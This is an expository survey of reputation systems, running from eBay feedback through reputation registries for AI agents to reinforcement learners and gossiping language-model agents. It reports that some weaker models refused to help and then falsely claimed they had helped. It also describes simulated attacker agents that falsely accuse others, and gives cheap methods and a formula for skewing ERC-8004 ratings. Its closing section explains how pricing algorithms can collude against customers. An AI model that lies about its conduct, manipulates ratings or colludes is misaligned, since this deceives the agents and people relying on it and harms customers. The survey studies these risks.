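
Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does appreciably better than one in which veterans refuse to cooperate with newcomers. Every equilibrium must leave newcomers worse off than veterans, or veterans would cheat and return under new names. Refusing to cooperate with newcomers does this most efficiently, because it transfers some of what they lose to the veterans. Mistreating newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would help them very little, because in a large population somebody makes a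 mistake in almost every round.

An entry fee could replace these dues without waste if all players valued money equally. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a poor player values money 100 times as much as a rich one. A fee that deters a rich player from cheating to gain 1 is worth at least 100 to a poor player, who stays away because the whole game offers an expected gain of only about 10 when α = 0.1.

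They prefer to let each person obtain a single permanent pseudonym for each marketplace or forum. An intermediary can use a cryptographic method called a blind signature to certify the pseudonym without learning what it is. Players would then trust newcomers who had a certificate and refuse those without one. This restores nearly full cooperation, as long as people can't use other people's real identities to get extra certificates.

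### Evidence from eBay

Ratings can improve conduct only if they affect what an agent earns, as they apparently do on eBay. Hazard and Singh cite work by Houser and Wooders showing that sellers with better reputations get more money for the same products, and Mui and colleagues report that several studies found such effects, especially for expensive items.

Higher prices give sellers a reason to be honest, but buyers might just be finding sellers who were already honest, as askers did in Lee's first experiment. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) describe the incentive for good behavior as a natural side effect of helping people choose partners.

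The most direct evidence of how users behave is observational. Friedman and Resnick cite Peter Kollock's finding that eBay users go out of their way to collect positive comments and avoid negative ones. They also mention a buyer whose purchase went wrong by accident. The seller sent him a cheque for more than the item's price and asked him not to leave a negative comment. Because the seller cared about its reputation, the buyer was compensated, but the failed sale also went unreported.

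Other raters may withhold complaints because they fear retaliation. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* reports earlier findings that eBay ratings were almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were highly correlated, which suggests that traders returned good ratings and retaliated against bad ones. Nearly perfect ratings may therefore reflect honest trade, withheld complaints or both.

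### Cairn, a shared memory for AI agents

AI agents increasingly depend on tools, data sources and other agents that they have never used before. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a rating system for these agents. An agent can look up a resource before using it and submit a rating between 0 and 1 afterwards. A small language model can also write the ratings automatically.

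Cairn's score is a version of the beta score. Each rating loses half its weight every three days, whether or not new ones arrive. If μ is the beta score computed from the remaining weights, and n is their total, Cairn reports

cμ + (1 − c)/2, where c = n/(n + 3).

The number c measures confidence. It pulls scores based on little evidence towards 0.5 and distinguishes an unrated agent, with c = 0, from one with a mixed record. Cairn does not recommend agents with c below 0.3, a mild form of the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe.

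An agent that has just received 40 perfect ratings has a score of 0.94, and one rating of 0 lowers it to 0.92. If nobody rates the agent again, its score moves close to 0.5 within a month, so it needs new good ratings to keep its reputation. The score of an agent with 40 ratings of 0 would also move close to 0.5 in that time, so an agent can lose a bad reputation by waiting.

The adjustment for confidence limits the damage from a single false accusation. A new agent's score falls only from 0.5 to 0.46 after a rating of 0. But the adjustment applies equally to true accusations, so it also softens the penalty for cheating. Suppose the earlier seller, with δ = 0.9, makes one sale a day and buyers pay V times its score. With three-day forgetting alone, cheating costs the seller about 0.43V in the long run. The confidence adjustment reduces this to 0.24V. If V = 3 and the saving from cheating,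 c, is 1, the seller would be honest without the adjustment and cheat every time with it.

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations with 100 random seeds, using a somewhat stronger confidence adjustment. When agents answered correctly at a fixed rate and raters were truthful, the final scores were within 0.017 of the true rates on average. The system caught 95 per cent of agents that behaved well at first and then misbehaved. When agents chose partners in proportion to their scores, a caught agent got little work while its ratings faded. It then returned to the pool, misbehaved and was caught again, much like the sellers who exploit buyers with short memories.

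Dishonest raters had little effect while they were in the minority. Once agents that rated everyone 0 were nearly as numerous as honest raters, the system condemned nearly all the honest agents. Colluders who rated one another highly and outsiders poorly escaped detection once they stopped being a minority. This is the reversal at x = 0.5 in the earlier calculation.

How agents used the scores mattered as much as the formula. Chard and colleagues measured detection by F1, which is 1 when the system flags every bad agent and no good ones.

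| How agents chose partners | F1 for detecting liars |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| In proportion to their scores | 0.94 |
| Only those above fixed minimums for score and confidence | 0.07 |

Under the strict rule, agents stopped dealing with suspects before gathering enough evidence to identify them. The rule may well make an individual agent safer, but when every agent follows it, the shared record stops improving. The same thing happened with the seller whose distrustful buyers stayed away.

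Chard and colleagues also applied Cairn to 5,000 of the most active commenters on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. A language model rated about three comments from each. The average rating was above 0.65 for 73 per cent of the agents and below 0.35 for 10 per cent, whose low ratings were mostly for low effort and self-promotion. These averages barely correlated with the agents' karma, the platform's measure of reputation. A second language model's ratings largely matched the first's (a correlation of 0.85), although two models can share the same mistakes.

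These results measure how well the system detects bad agents. They don't test whether agents behave better when others rate them, because the simulated agents followed fixed scripts, including the ones that turned bad, and the commenters on Moltbook had written their comments before Cairn rated them.

### ERC-8004, a public registry of ratings

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposed standard that would let AI agents from different organisations find and assess one another through a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. It defines separate registries for agents' identities, feedback and independent checks of their work.

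The feedback rules in Ethereum's *ERC-8004* have changed considerably. In a later draft, a client could submit a score from 0 to 100 only with a signed authorisation from the agent it was rating. This would have kept strangers from slandering an agent, but an agent could still authorise its own false identities, or withhold authorisation from a client it meant to cheat. The draft acknowledges that Sybil attacks remain possible and relies on other services to assess the reviewers.

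The version that went into use on Ethereum in January 2026 is more open. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that a reviewer needs no authorisation, deposit or previous dealings with the agent. The contract prevents an agent's registered owner or operators from rating it, but they can rate it from another address. An owner can also sell the agent's identity along with its good record, as in the market for brand names that Mailath and Samuelson studied.

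The registry does not define an official reputation score. Anyone who wants a score must choose which reviewers and kinds of feedback to include, and the contract then returns the average. The feedback includes ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenues in dollars, sometimes under the same label.

A plain average is also much easier to manipulate than a beta score, because the contract accepts almost any number. To move an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a target τ, an attacker submits

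(n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to 0. Under the beta formula, one rating would change the score of an agent with that many ratings by less than 0.001. Even a rating within the normal range is often enough to shift an agent's average substantially, since most agents have so few ratings. *AgentValve* reports that one top rating lifts the median rated agent above 90, a plausible threshold for trusting it.

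Xiong and colleagues examined all feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and flagged reviewers that appeared to be acting together under false identities.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
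| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

At these prices, giving an agent 100 false ratings costs $5.50 on Ethereum and 27 cents on Base. The registry for independent checks, which the standard's designers intended for tasks with more at stake, was not yet in use on any of the three.

The feedback records currently provide very little evidence about agents' conduct. *AgentValve* reports that more than 98 per cent of them contain neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task, so researchers cannot tell which ratings followed any work, let alone whether agents did better work once they had ratings to protect. Better filtering may eventually make the feedback useful, since the records are public and nobody can delete them.

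## Reinforcement learners and language-model agents with reputations

Unlike the scripted agents used to test Cairn, reinforcement learners can change their behavior in response to ratings, because they start without a strategy and gradually repeat whatever has earned them more. Language models start with habits and knowledge from their training text. Researchers have given reputations to both kinds of agent, but often had to add something else before the agents cooperated.

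### Q-learners under a good assessment rule

In Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, an agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted payoff it expects from taking action a in situation s. After receiving a payoff r and reaching a new situation s′, it moves the estimate a small step β towards what it has just learned:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β[r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

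It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random.

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, placed ten Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Helping lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by b. After each meeting, a central observer used stern judging to label both agents good or bad, with about one label in a thousand wrong. If everyone helps only partners labelled good, no other rule for responding to the labels can spread. Evolutionary models predict 70 to 75 per cent cooperation among ten agents at b = 5.

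The learners did much worse. After 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters each, they cooperated about 40 per cent of the time at b = 10. At b = 5 they did barely better than under a rule that labels everyone bad. Most ended up refusing to cooperate with anyone, which is also an equilibrium.

A short calculation shows why they settled there. Under stern judging, an agent's label depends only on its latest action and that partner's label, so a good label lasts for one round. If a share x of the other agents help only good partners, and the rest ignore labels, helping a good partner costs 1 and raises the help expected in the next round by xb. It therefore pays when

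δxb > 1.

At δ = 0.99 and b = 5, x must exceed about 0.20 for helping to earn more than refusing. Untrained agents treat both labels much the same, so x is close to zero and refusing earns more. As the agents learn to refuse, the labels influence their choices even less. The labels also have no built-in meaning, so an agent that happens to help only "bad" partners cancels out one that helps only "good" ones.

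Anastassacos and colleagues replaced some of the learners with "seeds", fixed agents that help only good partners. Cooperation rose sharply once seeds made up 20 per cent of the population, as the calculation predicts. With two seeds among ten agents, a learner meets a seed with probability 2/9, about 0.22, compared with 0.11 for a single seed. The learners adopted the seeds' rule rather than always helping, which would lose them their good label whenever they helped a bad partner. The seeds had no such effect when the central rule labelled everyone bad.

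To learn this, an agent must know when its own label is good, because Q-learning credits an action with later gains only through the situation it leads to. Anastassacos and colleagues say that the situations in the table consist only of the partner's label, but the rules they report also depend on the agent's own label. The learners could hardly have responded to the seeds if the table had left out their own labels.

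Another remedy changed each agent's reward to αU + (1 − α)S, where U was its actual payoff and S the payoff it would have got from meeting a copy of itself. If the agent treats the copy as it treats its partner, helping changes its reward by (1 − α)b − 1. At b = 5 and α = 0.6, helping adds 1 to the reward, so it is better even in a single round. (The paper's discussion sometimes treats α as the weight on introspection instead, which would make the gain larger.) Cooperation rose to as much as 75 per cent, but no higher, because some agents helped only those labelled good and others only those labelled bad. Adding 5 per cent of seeds raised cooperation to at least 90 per cent.

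Seeds leave the learners selfish but make a good reputation benefit them, whereas the introspective reward gives them a new goal, somewhat like the Bayesian Reciprocator's concern for agents of its own kind.

The problem became harder when a randomly chosen agent, either a learner or a seed, judged each meeting. Judges received no reward for judging well. Without help, the learners again refused everyone. Making half the population seeds raised cooperation among the learners to only 30 per cent, but adding introspective rewards raised it to 80 per cent. In about three-quarters of cases, the judges settled on scoring, which counts every refusal as bad. Constant helpers would usually undermine this rule, but here the seeds, which made up half the population, could not change their behavior.

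### Building reputation into the reward

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let every agent learn how to judge. They placed 400 agents on a square grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. An agent has two neural networks. One decides whether to cooperate, using its own and its neighbours' reputations, and the other rates each neighbour from 0 to 1. An agent's reputation P is a running average of the ratings it receives. During training, an agent with game payoff r receives

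r[β + (1 − β)P],

where β is now a weight between 0 and 1.

The table shows how often agents cooperated in two versions of the game. It restates Ren and colleagues' payoffs as the cost and benefit of helping.

| Agents' information and reward | Cost 0.1, benefit 1.1 | Cost 0.3, benefit 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' past actions, game payoff only | 0% | 0% |
| Reputations, game payoff only | 95% | 0% |
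| Reputations, payoff adjusted for reputation | 100% | 98% |

The middle row is the one that tests self-interested cooperation. Reputation alone was enough for cooperation when the benefit was eleven times the cost, but not when it was about four times. The Q-learners also did better at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10 than at 5.

In the bottom row, the adjustment removes most of the dilemma. An agent whose four neighbours all help gets 4 by helping in the harder game and 5.2 by refusing. With β = 0.5, a helper with a reputation of 1 still gets 4, but a refuser with a reputation of 0 gets 2.6, so refusing is worse even if the neighbours never respond to it. Reputation affects these agents' choices because the designers made their rewards depend on it.

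The agents did have to learn which neighbours deserved a high rating. Ren and colleagues train the rating network to get its owner better treatment, comparing what the agent gets from each neighbour with its average over all four. The printed formula sums these differences over all the neighbours, which always gives zero, so the actual training presumably keeps them separate. Another term penalises ratings that differ from those of other judges. A small penalty helped most, while a large one could damage cooperation when the temptation to refuse was strong.

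Cooperation fell at first, while the ratings were still uninformative. Groups of neighbouring cooperators survived this stage and expanded once agents learned to rate refusers close to 0. Agents were slower to give cooperators high ratings. At one of the harder settings, cooperators' average reputation was only about 0.75 at the end.

### A learned score that may not describe the partner

Multiplying payoffs by reputation has the odd side effect that an agent loses more from being exploited when its reputation is good, as Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose an agent helps four neighbours who all refuse to help in return, and each act of help subtracts 0.3 from its payoff before the multiplication. The agent receives −1.2 if its reputation is 1 but only −0.6 if its reputation is 0.

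Song and colleagues' own method, COOPER, trains agents on game payoffs alone. Each agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. A gossip module combines the agent's scores with those of its neighbours on a social network, and a policy network chooses an action. After the game, an interaction module updates the partner's score using the pair's last two meetings. Training adjusts all three parts together, so payoffs affect both the scores and the actions.

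In most experiments, ten agents met in random pairs for 50 rounds, with a cost of 0.3 and a benefit of 0.5. They exchanged scores over one of three networks: fully connected, scale-free, or small-world (mostly local links with a few long-range ones). Song and colleagues also used a grid game in which each agent can take coins of either color, but taking a coin of the other agent's color lowers that agent's reward by 2. The main baselines were PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method without reputation modules, and Ren and colleagues' method. Some comparisons included agents using stern judging and agents with Anastassacos and colleagues' introspective rewards.

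The best evidence of deliberate reputation-building comes from placing one COOPER agent among nine agents with fixed rules. In one test, the nine refused any partner with a score of 0.5 or lower. They raised a partner's score by 0.25 when it helped and lowered it by 0.25 when it refused. All scores began at 0, so without the COOPER agent nobody would have helped. The COOPER agent learned to help until the others helped it in return, and through gossip its example led them to help one another too. Gossip probably mattered a lot, since the agent would meet each partner only five or six times, and three acts of unreturned help would lower its payoff by 0.9. In a mixed group, it also learned to help unconditional cooperators slightly less often than the others, but it still helped them, apparently because other agents would have learned of its refusals through gossip.

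When all the agents were COOPER learners, they cooperated more than the baselines in the games tested, though only moderately in the coin game. The next table gives their cooperation rates on scale-free networks.

| Population and conditions | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| 10 agents, scores start at 0 | 73% |
| 30 agents | 40% |
| 60 agents | 34% |
| 10 agents, scores start at 1 | 38% |
| 10 agents, scores start at −1 | 56% |
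| 10 agents, scores start at random values | 48% |
| 10 agents that can misreport scores | 47% |

The larger populations trained for the same number of steps as the smaller ones, so longer training might have helped them. Song and colleagues suggest that gossip also takes longer to reach everyone in a larger population.

It is less clear that the learned score is a reputation. In their summary of the rule on fully connected networks, an agent helps a partner whose score is above −0.3 and refuses one whose score is below −0.6. The agent *lowers* the partner's score by about 1 after helping and raises it by about 1 after refusing.

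In this rule, the score depends on what the *judge* did, and the partner's conduct doesn't affect it. Two agents with scores of 0 both help, which lowers both scores to −1. Both then refuse, which returns their scores to 0, so the agents alternate between mutual help and mutual refusal. A reversed scale would not matter by itself, because if everyone gave helpful agents low scores and helped those with low scores, the system would work as well as the usual one.

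Song and colleagues claim that this is a Nash equilibrium, but the rule they print does not support the claim. An agent that follows it earns 0.2 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 0.1. An agent that always refuses earns 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.25, because its partner still helps every second round. In their proof, they consider an agent that refuses once and then returns to the rule. That agent earns 0.5 and then −0.3, which gives the same total as following the rule, 0.2, and slightly more after discounting.

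The rule may differ on other networks. On the scale-free network, hub agents behaved much like those on the fully connected one, while agents with few links helped more consistently. Song and colleagues conclude from the effects of different starting scores on the scale-free network that cooperators tend to receive higher scores, which conflicts with the rule for fully connected networks. Removing the interaction module prevented cooperation, and removing the gossip module reduced it, so the learned scores influence behavior. But neither result establishes that the scores carry information about a partner's past conduct. One could test this by giving a trained population a partner that always refuses to help and checking whether its score falls and the others stop helping it.

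### Language models that gossip

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) separates two questions: whether agents can discover reputation-based cooperation from their rewards, and whether gossip can coordinate agents that are already capable. It places the experiments with language models under the second question, since these agents can read a description of the game and explain their choices before the first round.

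An early experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), combined this ability with selection. Language models played a repeated donation game for ten generations. The more successful half of each generation survived and advised the new agents, who then wrote their own strategies. According to the summary in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), cooperation increased among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o.

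Selection may not explain these trends, because a model might tend to write a more generous strategy whenever it receives advice, whether or not generous agents earn more. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design cannot rule this out. Comparing their populations with populations without selection would help separate the two effects. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* includes such a condition in its own experiment.

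*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of gossip. Agents alternate between donor and recipient, and the same two never meet twice, so a recipient cannot repay its donor. Without gossip, only those two know what the donor did. With gossip, the recipient writes a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and later donors can read it.

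Every agent was instructed to maximise its own discounted payoff, with δ = 0.99, in a game that would continue indefinitely. The table shows average cooperation over five runs, using Zhu and colleagues' classification of the models.

| Model | Kind | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
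| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |

Gossip increased cooperation in every model, although the results for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen varied widely between runs. The agents within each comparison used the same model and had the same goal, so neither partner choice nor a different mix of types can explain the increase. Gossip also raised average payoffs in an investment game and in a market with buyers and sellers.

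These trials were short, although the agents believed the game was endless. The reported totals imply that each agent made only four decisions as a donor. Such a game also could not continue forever in a finite community, because the agents would run out of new partners.

### Why words worked better than labels

Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that gossip can sustain cooperation if δ is at least c/b. In their proposed equilibrium, recipients report each action truthfully, and donors help anyone who has never been reported for refusing. This is scoring again, so a donor damages its own record by refusing a known refuser. If δ is above c/b, the donor would do better to help the refuser, so the threat to punish is not credible.

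A rule that excused agents for refusing known refusers would solve this, and agents can explain such an excuse in words. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply if the agents had no agreed meaning for the numbers. Even after learning that 1 was positive and 0 negative, several models cooperated less than with full messages. The Q-learners also struggled with labels that had no built-in meaning, but language models already share the meanings of words such as "selfish" and "generous".

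### Calculation or cooperative habit

A model that writes about trust and reputation before helping may be repeating familiar language about cooperation. How its behavior responds to changes in the incentives is better evidence of whether future payoffs affect its choices.

Zhu and colleagues tested language-model agents with and without gossip, in games with and without a known last round. When agents knew which round would be the last, the reasoning models mostly refused to cooperate, even with gossip. Some chat models still cooperated at high rates, contrary to backward induction. When the game had no known end, cooperation generally increased with the discount factor, especially among reasoning models. GPT-4o Mini's 36 per cent cooperation rate without gossip also suggests a cooperative habit, since nobody who could reward its help would hear about it.

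The reasoning models' behavior therefore depended more on what they would gain by cooperating. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 study by Piedrahita and colleagues, which suggested that stronger reasoning makes models less cooperative. But the reasoning and chat models differed mainly when cooperating did not benefit them. With gossip and no known last round, the four reasoning models cooperated 85 per cent of the time on average, and the chat models 87 per cent.

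The models' explanations fit this pattern. Those from DeepSeek's reasoning model often mentioned that a good reputation would bring help from others later. Those from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which cooperated less, tended to focus on the immediate loss from helping and leave out the possibility that others would reward it. In their messages, reasoning models usually criticised refusals, while chat models mostly described them neutrally.

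However, the instructions already supplied much of the reasoning. They described the agent as rational and far-sighted and told it to consider whether a different choice would increase its total payoff. Agents with gossip also read that the message about them would remain visible to everyone. The game is a textbook example, so a model may have learned from its training text that rational players refuse when the last round is known, and it could then give the right answer without working it out.

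Zhu and colleagues found that explicit hints about equilibrium reasoning helped some weaker models but were not the main cause of cooperation. They described the agent's goal the same way in all conditions, which makes the effect of gossip easier to identify but does not test whether the result depends on that description. A stronger test would present the same payoffs as an unfamiliar task, without words such as "cooperate" and "defect", and check whether the models still respond to δ and to a known last round.

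### Agents that lie about others

Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to help and never posted messages. The others helped it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated. In another test, two attackers always refused to help, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. An agent that reads a false accusation against itself knows the accuser is unreliable and can give less weight to the accuser's other messages.

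When donors could also report on their own conduct, the stronger reasoning models remained cooperative and mostly honest. Some weaker models refused to help and then claimed they had helped, which reduced their payoffs in the long run.

These attackers all misbehave from the start. A more difficult opponent would help and report truthfully until others trusted its reports, then start refusing to help and falsely accusing others. It would have little time to build trust in a game with four donor decisions per agent. Zhu and colleagues warn that people could also misuse a gossip system to exclude agents unfairly. Their game doesn't penalize false accusations, and, unlike the peer-prediction payments described earlier, it doesn't reward recipients for telling the truth.

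### When customers pay for cooperation

Agents can genuinely cooperate with one another while harming everyone else. Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs 4 to make, to ten customers. Each firm charges either 7 or 8. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The table lists each firm's profit.

| | Other firm charges 8 | Other firm charges 7 |
|---|---|---|
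| **Firm charges 8** | 20, 20 | 0, 30 |
| **Firm charges 7** | 30, 0 | 15, 15 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means charging 8. With grim trigger, both firms can keep charging 8 when δ is at least 2/3. Each firm then earns 5 more per round than if both charged 7, and the customers together pay 10 more. If some customers also stopped buying because of the higher price, the customers would lose more than the firms gained.

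Algorithms can sustain such an arrangement without exchanging messages. In this example, each firm needs to remember only the previous round. It charges 8 if both firms charged 8 in that round, and 7 otherwise. Economists call tacit coordination between price-setting learning programs "algorithmic collusion."

*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that independent Q-learners can maintain cooperation. The result applies to agents that remember a fixed number of recent rounds, and to strict equilibria, in which any agent that deviates lowers its own payoff. If the agents' Q-values start close enough to those that support such an equilibrium, and the agents update them in small enough steps, they will very probably always favour its strategies. If the agents are patient enough, these equilibria can produce almost any payoffs that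 the folk theorem allows.

The theorem does not imply that firms will reach the high price, because charging 7 in every round is also a strict equilibrium. In Anastassacos and colleagues' experiment, learners that started without useful estimates ended up at the uncooperative equilibrium. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues cite 2020 work by Calvano and colleagues and by Assad and colleagues as evidence that pricing algorithms can still learn to collude.

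The interventions that help agents cooperate could therefore also help firms collude. Seeding a market with programs that match high prices and punish cuts would make undercutting less attractive to the other sellers, just as Anastassacos and colleagues' seeds made refusing less attractive. A public record of past prices would make cuts easier to detect. The agents of Ren and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues count as successful when average cooperation or payoffs rise within the group. In the pricing example, both measures would improve while customers paid more.
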